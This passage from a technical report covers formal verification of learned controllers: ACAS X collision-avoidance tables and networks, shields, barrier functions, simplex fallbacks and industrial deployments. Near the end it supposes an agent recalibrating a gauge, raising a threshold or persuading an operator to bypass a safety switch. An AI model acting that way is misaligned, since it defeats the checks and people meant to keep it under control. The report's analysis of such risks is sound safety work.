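The table is optimal by construction, but only for the chosen penalties, so it still needs to be verified. If the penalty for an NMAC is 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, and we ignore other penalties, the system will alert the pilot only when doing so lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than 1 in 10,000. The optimisation doesn't show how many NMACs would still occur under this policy, whether real pilots behave like the modelled ones, or what happens between the table's entries.

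### Checking the table against its own model

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, at NASA's Ames Research Center, first tried existing probabilistic model checkers. These tools couldn't express the interpolation between table entries or load a finished table for checking. PRISM loaded a simplified version of the model, but the researchers stopped it after ten minutes because it still hadn't converted the model into a form it could analyse. They also wanted finer grids, and dividing each of the three continuous variables five times as finely raises the number of states to 536 million.

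They therefore wrote their own tool, which uses the countdown to save memory. Values at time t depend only on those at time t − 1, so the tool needs to keep only a fortieth of the values in memory. It also recalculates transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them, and running on 12 processor cores made it about nine times as fast. The improvements are specific to problems with this structure, and the researchers suggest car collision avoidance as another example.

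From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was about 1 in 1,400. When only runs in which the pilot always reacts immediately were counted, the highest probability fell to about 1 in 43 million. The first figure therefore depends mostly on a guess about human reaction times, and improving the table could do little to prevent NMACs when the pilot ignores its advice. In a typical example of the remaining NMACs, the other aircraft changed its climb rate twice, each time at just the wrong moment.

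Plots of the table had shown that it gave no advice during the last 12 seconds or so when both aircraft were level and less than 100 feet apart in height. An alert that comes too late to help still incurs a penalty, so the optimiser leaves it out, even though silence could mislead the pilot. The model checker showed that the chance of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state. It also found runs in which the system issued advice, withdrew it and then issued advice in the opposite direction. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspected that the penalties encouraged this, since a brief pause might avoid the penalty for reversing an instruction directly.

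The choice of grid had a large effect on the results. Averaged over a set of dangerous encounters, the original table's NMAC probability was 0.000485 on one grid and 0.000290 on a much finer one. Nearly 39 million simulated encounters, which needed no grid for the aircraft's motion, gave an estimate between 0.000248 and 0.000258 with 95% confidence. The coarser grid gave almost twice the simulated risk, but it could also have underestimated it, because the grid is not a sound over-approximation.

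With the original costs, optimising on a finer grid also produced a table with fewer alerts but more NMACs. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou then set targets for each kind of event and searched for costs that would meet them. On finer grids they found tables with 15–17% fewer NMACs than the original and no worse performance on the other measures. When they checked one of these tables on an even finer grid, it still had fewer NMACs but issued slightly more alerts. They used an earlier, published version of ACAS X because they didn't have access to the current one.

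Two years later, a team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which was helping to develop ACAS X, took a similar approach. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) combined the aircraft and ACAS X in one Markov chain. For every state, they computed the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) or an undesirable series of instructions, along with the most likely route to it. They then checked many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system. The simulations matter because a model checker that uses the designers' assumptions can't show that those assumptions are wrong.

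### Safe regions

A group led from Carnegie Mellon University used the continuous equations of flight, rather than the designers' MDP, to work out where each piece of advice is safe (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). They then compared the results with the real ACAS Xa table.

Suppose two level aircraft at the same height are flying straight towards each other, and one pilot receives the instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. If the pilot responds at once with a quarter of g, about 8.05 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches that climb rate after about three seconds. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is

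h(t) = 25t − 25² / (2 × 8.05) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

The climbing aircraft needs to gain more than 100 feet, which takes about 5.6 seconds. The instruction is safe if the two aircraft will take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Climbing harder only increases the separation, so this calculation covers every pilot who obeys at least this well. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the minimum time rises to about 10.6 seconds.

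Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas of this kind and proved them with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The formulas cover different climb rates and allow for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way before complying. They assume perfect sensors, an equipped aircraft that never turns, and an intruder that never turns or changes its climb rate. Because the formulas use symbols instead of fixed numbers, the proofs don't have to be redone when the designers release a new table.

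Checking an entry in the table then takes only a little arithmetic, so the group could check all 648,591,384,375 combinations of values the table covers. With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable", where unresolvable means that no available advice meets the safety condition. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, in which the table's advice fails the condition but some other available advice meets it.

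The 97.7% is therefore not the share proved safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) gives a more detailed count, limited to about 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not already issued an instruction. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, almost 8% were counterexamples and another 5–7% were unresolvable.

Most of those counterexamples are less serious than they sound, because the first formulas required each piece of advice to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a mild instruction and strengthens it later. The 2016 paper adds a condition that allows advice if a later instruction can still correct it. Under that condition, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, at most 0.14% of the table. In one of them, the equipped aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute,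 and an intruder 300 feet above is descending at 3,000. The table's advice is to keep descending. ACAS X can order a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder catches up whatever instruction follows. An immediate instruction to climb would have avoided the NMAC.

The formulas are proved, but Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison itself as a thorough test, not a verification. ACAS X interpolates between table entries, and the advice at an intermediate point can differ from the advice at every surrounding entry. The comparison also omits the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground or when both aircraft carry the system.

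The assumption that the intruder flies straight is a serious weakness in a system for emergencies. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replaced it by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. ACAS X issues advice, the equipped aircraft's pilot chooses an acceleration, and the intruder, who need not cooperate, then chooses its own. They proved conditions under which the first pilot can always avoid a collision. The intruder's manoeuvres must stay within limits, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft that keeps closing in. The earlier theorem covered every pilot who complied with the advice, but this more realistic one shows only that a successful response exists, and the pilot still has to choose it.

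### Replacing the table with neural networks

Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers proposed training neural networks to imitate the tables. For an early ACAS Xu table, this cut storage by a factor of about 1,000. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two open-source systems to study the idea, because the real ones were not all public. VerticalCAS resembles an early ACAS Xa, and HorizontalCAS resembles an early ACAS Xu. The VerticalCAS networks take up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table. They give the same advice as the table only 94.9% of the time, so a proof about the table doesn't carry over to them.

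The prototype ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification tools. Katz and colleagues used the tool Reluplex to check properties of single decisions, such as whether the networks output a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties sanity checks, since they don't establish that the aircraft stay apart over time.

For a closed-loop proof, Julian and Kochenderfer combined a network verifier with a region-based method like Bacci and Parker's, following the regions forward until they reached an NMAC or found no new states. This method checks whether an NMAC is possible at all, however unlikely, so they had to assume tighter limits on the aircraft's movements than in the MDP. For VerticalCAS, they also assumed that the intruder stays level. The check took 5.5 processor-hours for VerticalCAS and 227 for HorizontalCAS, which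 required 14.8 billion verifier queries.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the prototype itself, a set of 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. They added a step that rounds distances, speeds and angles before the networks receive them. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a program can run the networks on each one. They then worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision (NMAC) to check whether it could begin with the aircraft out of range of each other. They replayed any such path they found on the original networks without rounding.

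Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable assumptions, the search usually found a collision course in under a minute, and the original networks failed on it too. They did obtain a proof when they restricted the equipped aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). That proof took 32 minutes and covers only the version with rounding. Those speeds are faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof is of little use for an ordinary drone.

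| Networks | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Accelerations within 5 ft/s² of the assumed values | Proved safe |
| VerticalCAS | Three-second pilot delay | Safe only after a limit on reversals |
| HorizontalCAS | Speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, exact turns | Proved safe |
| HorizontalCAS, retrained | Same speeds, turn rates within 0.2° per second | Proved safe |
| HorizontalCAS | Equal speeds, or position errors of up to 5% | No proof |
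| ACAS Xu prototype with rounding | Speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s | Proved safe |
| ACAS Xu prototype with rounding | Own speed 1,000–1,200 ft/s | Proved safe |
| ACAS Xu prototype, original | Full range of speeds | Collisions found |

The two papers' results are consistent. When Bak and Tran used the same fixed speeds as Julian and Kochenderfer, the rounded prototype passed in about a minute. The failures appeared when they allowed the speeds to vary, especially with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. "No proof" in the table is also a weaker result than "collisions found", because Julian and Kochenderfer's method overestimates where the aircraft can go and may include an NMAC that could never happen.

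### How correct local proofs can coexist with an unsafe system

One of the standard single-decision properties requires the networks to order a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A correct proof of this property doesn't rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran found. In one of them, the networks order a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the equipped aircraft is flying too slowly to get clear. This satisfies the property, which doesn't require the turn to be early or large enough to avoid a collision.

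In another case, a faster intruder approaches from behind. The equipped aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks steer it back. A property about intruders straight ahead doesn't cover this case, and engineers who write such properties one at a time can easily miss it.

The networks take the intruder's bearing as a number from −180° to +180°, and both ends of that range mean directly behind the aircraft. A few seconds before a third collision, the bearing jumps from one end to the other and the command changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. A robustness check that varies the bearing slightly around one end wouldn't include the other, so the networks could pass the check at both ends.

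When Julian and Kochenderfer added a three-second pilot delay to VerticalCAS, they found that a series of reasonable instructions can also lead to failure. If the intruder is slightly above, the networks advise the pilot to descend. But the pilot may still be following an earlier instruction to climb and may pass above the intruder. The advice then reverses to a climb, and by the time the pilot responds, it may have reversed again. Each instruction suits the aircraft's positions at that moment, but the aircraft can stay close together until there is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Julian and Kochenderfer removed the problem by counting reversals and blocking the second one.

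Local checks can still establish closed-loop safety if the property they test comes from an analysis of the aircraft's motion. The safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues are conditions on one advisory in one state. These conditions suffice because a separate proof shows that, under the stated assumptions, an advisory that meets them prevents an NMAC from then on. Nobody had such a proof for the sanity checks, which engineers chose because a good system ought to pass them.

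### What regulators accept and what flies

Regulators have accepted the table-based design, at least in principle. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, published a performance standard for ACAS Xa in June 2023. EUROCAE (2023) describes the system as a last resort that works independently of air traffic control. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, then proposed allowing aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS. FlightGlobal called the resulting law the first major change to Europe's collision-avoidance rules since 2015. According to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*, the law took effect on 10 March 2025 and applies to aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes.

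It is unclear how many aircraft use ACAS Xa. The FAA has had an equipment standard for it since February 2020, but undated FAA slides, available by May 2025, show that no manufacturer had applied for certification under that standard and that a revised one was in review. A 2026 article published by the International Federation of Airworthiness claims that commercial aircraft already carry an approved "AI-augmented system" that takes precedence over air traffic controllers. If that system is ACAS Xa, it was presumably approved after the slides were written.

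American lawmakers have been considering whether to require ACAS X. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports that, of several systems tested in an MIT simulation of the accident, only ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters, consistently avoided the collision. AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House* describes a bill that would extend the use of ACAS Xa and require ACAS Xr for helicopters in the busiest airspace. Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026) reported that a revised version set a deadline of the end of 2031 for aeroplanes. Ryan's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026) reported that the House and Senate still had competing bills in late July.

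The European rules and the American proposals concern ACAS X, which uses a table rather than a neural network. Its designers chose a table partly because regulators could certify it once and manufacturers could install updates without changing any code. The verified networks are still research systems, and there is no public sign that any certified aircraft relies on one for collision advice.

Certification methods for learned components have developed more slowly. In 2024 EASA issued guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance. The roadmap describes how the agency plans to develop its methods, so it doesn't specify what evidence a manufacturer would need to get a collision-avoidance network approved. Bak and Tran suggest that their rounding step could help, because it makes a network behave like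 a large lookup table that a program can check exhaustively. Aircraft would then have to use the rounding step in flight, which would make the network's advice slightly worse.

### What the designers got from it

The safe regions had the clearest effect on the real system. In one counterexample, the equipped aircraft is climbing and would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude, but the table's advice is to stop climbing, which leads to an NMAC about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem largely to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the ACAS X team began improving that part of the system. But according to the 2016 paper, the team had independently found a very similar case through simulation, so the fix can't be credited to verification alone.

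The other counterexamples gave the team a large set of difficult test cases. Engineers ran many of them on the full system, which resolved many, but not all, of the encounters with later instructions. The team then focused on cases that no later instruction could correct and passed those on for further testing. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou similarly found the example runs and plots that their tool generated more useful than the model-checking results.

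Verification also led researchers to consider changes to how the system chooses its advice. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three options with the ACAS X team: penalise advice outside the safe regions when computing the table, replace such advice during flight, or lower its score using the adjustments that ACAS X already makes in flight. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for alerting and retrained the networks. The retrained networks worked despite small variations in turn rate that had made the originals fail, but they also alerted more often, which can lead pilots to distrust a system.

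It is difficult to say how much safer verification made flying. In the developers' simulations, a tuned version of ACAS X had 59% less collision risk than TCAS, but that improvement came from modelling, optimisation and more than a year of adjustment. The verification studies report no comparable figure for their effect on the final system. The closest is von Essen and Giannakopoulou's 15–17% reduction in near mid-air collisions, which applies to an early version of the model and came from a better search for its cost values.

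Bak and Tran measured what their backward search added to random testing. They ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were at different heights and converging vertically. Only about seven ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and in all of those the equipped aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less. The backward search found an NMAC at 964 feet per second. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, so this case may never matter in practice, but the networks' designers had included that speed in the system's intended operating range.

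## Safety filters and industrial control

Engineers have to verify a collision-avoidance network again whenever they retrain it. With a safety filter, which checks or overrides the actions a controller proposes, they verify only the filter. If their proof covers every action the controller could propose, they can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour this approach because critical components need near-complete understanding, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Understanding a component also makes tests of it more informative. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test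 makes another 10n hours without failure likely. Engineers can reach such confidence in a filter that compares one measurement with one limit, but not yet in a network with millions of weights.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that a program computes from an MDP, without looking at the trained policy. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this kind of work synthesis: the program generates a correct component from a specification instead of checking an existing one. For each state s and action a, it computes the risk of taking a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards:

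r(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′)

Here m(s′) is the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy can achieve from s′, and it equals 1 if s′ is itself a failure state. While the system runs, the shield looks up r for every available action and blocks those whose r exceeds a threshold λ. The policy chooses among the rest.

The overheating pump from the start of the report makes a convenient test. Its safest policy always uses setting A and fails with probability 0.011, so in the warning state

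r(A) = 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.011 ≈ 0.011

r(B) = 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.011 ≈ 0.054

With λ = 0.02, the shield blocks setting B, and the pump meets its limit whatever network is in charge.

With a looser threshold of λ = 0.06, the shield allows B every time, but a network that always picks B fails with probability 0.077, which exceeds the threshold. The risk of 0.054 assumed that the pump would switch to A after using B once, but the network doesn't have to switch. To bound the risk of a whole run, engineers have to compute the highest failure probability of any policy that uses only allowed actions.

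The shield also needs a rule for states in which every action's risk exceeds λ. The shield that Jansen and colleagues published in 2020 compares each action with the safest one available and blocks those that are much riskier, so at least one action always remains.

Because m takes every possible policy into account, the program has to solve the full MDP and can't save work by following one policy, as COOL-MC does. But the MDP only has to describe the hazard. A network that runs the pump might use electricity prices and production schedules, and the shield can ignore both as long as they don't change how the pump heats up and fails. The plant may want a network even when this MDP is small enough to solve, because the solution gives the safest way to run the pump but not the most profitable one.

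### Control barrier functions

For a system that changes continuously, engineers can often write the filter as an inequality. For example, a trained network might set the inflow to a water tank 300 cm high. At full inflow, the level rises 1 cm per second. The outlet might be blocked at any time, so engineers have to design the filter as if no water leaves.

A control barrier function b assigns each state a number that is at least zero where the system is safe and negative where it isn't. For the tank, b can be 300 − L, where L is the level in centimetres. The filter allows an action only if

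db/dt ≥ −α · b

where α is a positive constant. The margin b may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If the inequality always holds, b after t seconds is at least b(0) · e^(−αt), which never falls below zero. For the tank, the inequality becomes a limit on how fast the level may rise:

rate of rise ≤ α · (300 − L)

Let α be 0.1 per second. At 280 cm the limit is 2 cm per second, more than the inflow can deliver, so the filter does nothing. At 295 cm the limit is 0.5 cm per second. If the network commands 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5, the smallest correction that restores the inequality. At 300 cm the filter stops the inflow.

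With several valves or motors, the filter has to search for the smallest correction. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety design for laboratories run by AI, writes the search as

u* = argmin ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to the barrier inequality

where u_AI is the AI's command and u* is what the equipment receives. If the command already satisfies the inequality, the two are equal. The method assumes that the system is control-affine, meaning that its rate of change is a term independent of the command plus a term proportional to it. The inequality is then linear in u, and the search becomes a quadratic programme, which computers solve fast enough to filter commands as they arrive.

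Finding b is harder than using it, because in every safe state the equipment must be able to carry out at least one action that satisfies the inequality. The function 300 − L fails this requirement if the valve is slow. Suppose each command takes ten seconds to affect the inflow. The filter first commands a lower inflow at 290 cm, full inflow continues for ten seconds, and the level reaches 300 cm with water still pouring in. A filter for a car has the same problem if b depends only on the distance to the car in front, because brakes take time to work. Engineers have to account for the delay or the speed in b.

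### Simplex designs and the last safe moment

A simplex design handles such delays by preparing a fallback in advance. It has an advanced controller, a simple backup controller and a switch between them. Engineers prove that the backup keeps the system safe starting from any state in a recoverable set, and that the switch hands over to the backup before the advanced controller could take the system out of that set. Neither proof depends on how the advanced controller works.

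Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, delay the handover until the latest time at which it is still certain to work. They divide the possible states into four regions, which are easy to calculate for the tank. The backup simply closes the valve. Assume that:

- the valve takes ten seconds to close, with full inflow until then;
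- the switch reads the level every five seconds;
- the gauge is accurate to within 2 cm.

The level can rise 10 cm while the valve closes, so the switch must send the command by the time the true level is 290 cm. The level can rise another 5 cm before the next reading, so the switch may wait for that reading only if the true level is 285 cm or less. Since the gauge might read 2 cm too low, the switch has to close the valve whenever the reading is above 283 cm.

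| True level | Region | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 285 cm | Safeable | The switch can wait for the next reading |
| 285–290 cm | Critical | Only closing the valve now is certain to prevent an overflow |
| 290–300 cm | Unsafe | Closing the valve may help, but with no guarantee |
| Above 300 cm | Failed | The tank has overflowed |

Suppose the tank starts at 200 cm with the valve fully open. After 80 seconds a perfect gauge reads 280 cm, and the switch leaves the valve open. After 85 seconds the gauge reads 285 cm, the switch closes the valve, and the water stops at 295 cm. If the gauge reads 2 cm low, it shows 283 cm at 85 seconds, so the switch leaves the valve open until 90 seconds, the last safe moment, and the water stops at exactly 300 cm.

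This argument covers every inflow command the network could send, including the worst an attacker could choose. By the same argument, reading the gauge every second would raise the threshold from 283 to 287 cm. But the proof depends on the delays being right. If the valve took 14 seconds to close, the level could reach 304 cm.

Kouskoulas and colleagues built a safety controller of this kind for ACAS X. To allow for a pilot's reaction time, they assume the aircraft may do anything within a stated range until the pilot responds. They treat the main controller's unknown future actions the same way. If events violate the assumptions and no plan is certain to work, their controller picks the plan that comes closest to meeting the safety condition.

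Many systems have no verified backup controller. In 2022, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues proposed a black-box simplex design that leaves both the main controller and the backup unverified. Before each action, the backup suggests a short series of commands to follow it. A checker predicts where the action and those commands could lead. It approves the action only if the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as being parked, in the case of a car. The system then takes the action and stores the commands. If the next check fails, it carries out the stored commands instead. A poor backup therefore causes unnecessary interventions, but no accidents as long as the predictions are sound. Without the condition on the final state, a five-second look-ahead could approve an action that makes a crash unavoidable in the sixth second.

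Checking the particular action also wastes less capacity than a fixed threshold. Suppose the inflow is steady at 0.2 cm per second and the network's output would keep it there. The next five seconds add 1 cm and closing the valve adds 2 cm, so the check allows the action up to a true level of 297 cm. The fixed threshold had to be set for full inflow, so it stopped the network 12 cm lower.

### Learned controllers in industry

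Process plants separated control from protection long before anyone proposed neural networks as controllers. One system runs the process, and another, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts it down when a measurement passes a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers keep the parts that deal with hazards as small and simple as possible, then protect them from faults in everything else. A plant that installs a learned controller can leave its protection system unchanged.

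Standards rate these protection systems by safety integrity level. At level 2, a system that rarely has to act fails on between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it. Probabilistic model checking can help establish such figures. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe its use on two airbag designs, where it revealed the precise causes of violations of the safety standard. The Markov chain in such work represents sensors and components that break down, and includes no trained policy. A plant could therefore benefit considerably from probabilistic verification without verifying its neural network.

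The best-known industrial example of a learned controller is the AI system that cools Google's data centres. In 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that they had given it direct control of cooling at several sites. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best settings that met a list of safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% at first to about 30% some months later. The companies reported these safeguards and measurements but no formal proof about the networks or the checks. They also said they had deliberately kept the system within narrow limits, which reduced the energy savings.

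In early 2022 a reinforcement-learning controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves on a distillation column that staff had controlled by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't manage it. The controller had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's owner adopted it permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. The public evidence for the controller consists of simulation and field results.

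Grid operators have been more cautious about handing over control. LF Energy presents AINETUS, a project whose contributors include the French grid operator RTE, as AI support for human operators working under time pressure. The person receiving the advice does the safety filter's job, but without a proof of safety and only as fast as they can judge the advice.

These cases are good evidence that learned controllers can save energy in real plants, but much weaker evidence about the risk of rare accidents. A controller that causes a serious failure once a year could still complete a 35-day trial without an incident, so most of the confidence in its safety has to come from the protections around it.

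### ARIA's application projects

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to add the missing proofs through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme planned a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI controller against an environment model and a safety specification. According to the call for proposals, ARIA wanted its application projects to show that quantitative guarantees could make AI usable in safety-critical industries.

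The energy project, SAGEflex, ran from February 2025 to May 2026. It dealt with home batteries, heat pumps and other small devices. There are too many of these for a grid operator to control centrally. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says multi-agent reinforcement learning could coordinate them, but the lack of safety guarantees keeps the industry from adopting it. The team therefore planned a set of test problems and a software platform that would eventually support ARIA's gatekeeper.

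Its main published result is a training method, described in *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), that trained 1,000 separate networks in 15 minutes, each controlling one device on a simulated local grid. Without voltage limits in training, the voltage on one test day exceeded the permitted maximum by up to 3.6% of the nominal voltage. With the limits included, the largest excess was just under 1%, and the day's cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724. Over a month of test days, the method was still about 12% cheaper than a simple fixed strategy. Zhou and colleagues measured these violations but did not prove a bound on them.

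Each of the 1,000 neural networks would be easy to verify on its own, with eight inputs and a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. But voltage depends on all the devices together, and on sunshine and household demand, so proofs about separate networks wouldn't show that it stays within its limit. In the simulation, a battery stops charging when it is full, and a separate feedback controller keeps each home within its temperature range. Simple local mechanisms can enforce these limits because each limit concerns only one device. The simulation has no comparable mechanism for the voltage limit, which requires information about the whole power network.

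The project's other listed output concerns AI data centres. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a demonstration in which reinforcement learning adjusts the power limits of groups of processors so that a data centre can help stabilise the grid's frequency.

The start-up HASH led SAILS, a project on biopharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team also produced a library of supply-chain processes, mathematical models of those processes, synthetic data and a set of possible uses. One use is a system that would recommend manufacturing recipes, with a safety layer to reject any recipe outside validated limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure or stirring speed. Another would reroute medicines before they became too warm. The report contains no verified controller,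 and the team scheduled pilots with companies for 2026.

The interviews help explain why guarantees are hard to introduce even where the hazards are familiar. Much of the data was inaccessible or confined to individual machines, and suppliers were often unwilling to share theirs. Experienced staff knew many of the decision rules from memory, and most respondents didn't want full automation soon. The team concluded that companies would probably have to start with monitoring and prediction tools, although the gatekeeper is meant for systems that choose actions. The lack of models held this project back more than any weakness in the verification algorithms did.

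For automated driving, ARIA gave £460,000 to the SAFER-ADS project. University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) announced plans to simulate a complete driving system that uses frontier AI and to produce a safety case compatible with existing car standards. Even if this work fully succeeded in simulation, the system would still have to move to real roads. Another project, with AstraZeneca, runs until November 2027, according to University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3*.

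ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says existing projects will run to completion, but the agency dropped the planned second phase for physical systems when it changed strategy. The first phase produced useful groundwork but, on the published evidence from SAGEflex and SAILS, did not produce the proof of concept ARIA had asked for, a learned controller with a quantitative guarantee in a working industry.

### Does a filter make the controller's intelligence irrelevant?

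The tank's overflow proof covers every command the network could send, so under its assumptions, even a more capable network can't make the tank overflow. Few other safety methods offer this guarantee, and it is the best reason to verify filters before controllers. However, a controller's behaviour can affect several of the proof's assumptions.

A plant's safety depends partly on how often it relies on its protection system. Suppose a water tank's protection system fails on one in 200 of the occasions when it has to act. If the old controller let the water reach the limit once a year, the tank would overflow about once in 200 years. A network rewarded for throughput might keep the tank nearly full and reach the limit 50 times a year. The same protection system would then allow an overflow about every four years. Operators can count these interventions and withdraw a controller that causes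 too many, or train the controller with a penalty for each one. Either measure makes the safety argument depend on the controller's quality as well as the protection system.

A filter also covers only the hazards in its specification. The tank's filter won't stop the network from running the tank dry, spoiling the product or wearing out the valve by constantly opening and closing it. Engineers can add a rule for each of these, and in an established industry they have decades of accident reports to work from. Hazards also change after installation. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* that a new obstacle can invalidate a barrier certificate. Their method repairs the certificate around the obstacle and leaves the rest unchanged. If that isn't enough, it also adjusts the policy, and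 as a last resort it retrains locally. This reduces the work of updating, but somebody still has to notice the new hazard and describe it.

Faulty sensors are a more serious difficulty. In 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in England, and the independent high-level switch didn't work either. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. No neural network was involved, but even a perfectly verified switching rule would have failed, because it would have received the wrong level. The usual remedy is to install several types of sensor and test them regularly, which works well for levels, pressures and temperatures.

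A safety filter works less well when it has to recognise things. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car generally needs machine learning to detect other vehicles, so it depends on the kind of component it was meant to replace. A driving filter also has to predict what those vehicles will do. *SanDRA* (2025) takes driving decisions from a language model and rejects any that would leave the car without a legal path at some point in the next few steps. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its traffic predictions, and it needs a separate procedure for when they are wrong. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a model that interprets camera images to assess whether a planned path looks safe. Such models can be overconfident, so the method calibrates their outputs statistically. Both methods may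 well make driving safer, but they rely on a forecast or another learned system, whereas the tank's proof relied on a gauge with a known error.

In reply, Bloomfield and Rushby propose building guards in layers. An outer guard may use machine learning if a simpler guard checks it, and so on down to a component that engineers can fully verify. For a car, the innermost guard might be emergency braking based on radar distance. It would prevent fewer kinds of accident than a guard that analyzed the whole scene, but engineers would have much better reasons to trust it.

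Every filter also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. Closing the valve is safe for a tank that might overflow. But if the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, closing the valve could cause a worse accident than an overflow. The filter then has to keep the level between two limits, and a long enough interruption in supply might leave no action that respects both. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a grid operator who disconnects an overloaded line shifts its current onto other lines. In such systems the backup has to be a competent controller itself, which makes it harder to verify.

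Even a filter that works perfectly can disrupt operations. The tank's switch intervenes 17 cm below the rim, and false alarms can stop a whole production line. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) defends a safety layer that drives less like a human than the main system does, because safety matters more than style when the layer takes over. That is reasonable if the layer rarely takes over. A filter that intervenes constantly in effect becomes the controller, and the operator loses the benefit the learned policy was supposed to provide. Staff may also be tempted to switch the filter off.

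When the controller is small enough, engineers can verify it directly and do without a filter. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that sets antibiotic doses. It verifies a property of the network's single decisions and proves that this property keeps the drug below its upper safety limit indefinitely. Verifying the network directly avoids a filter's sudden interventions, but engineers have to check the network again whenever they retrain it. Like the tank's filter, the proof covers one hazard, so a patient could still receive too little of the drug. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on synthetic data, so the case study doesn't show how well it would treat real patients.

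The tank's proof also assumes that the network can affect the plant only through the inflow command. Engineers can enforce this with wiring if the network has a fixed purpose and a single output. An agent that can log in to the plant's computers might recalibrate the gauge, raise the threshold or persuade an operator to bypass the switch. Filters on software agents' tool calls have the same problem. In those systems, safety depends heavily on the controller's intelligence unless engineers also prevent the controller from reaching the filter, its sensors and the people who maintain them.

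## When a proof about a model holds in the real world

The proof about the water tank fails if the valve closes more slowly than the engineers assumed, or if an agent can reach the gauge. Every proof about a trained policy depends on assumptions like these. Tests on the real system need fewer assumptions, but they become impractical when failures have to be very rare, which is the main reason to use a model.

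### Where testing runs out

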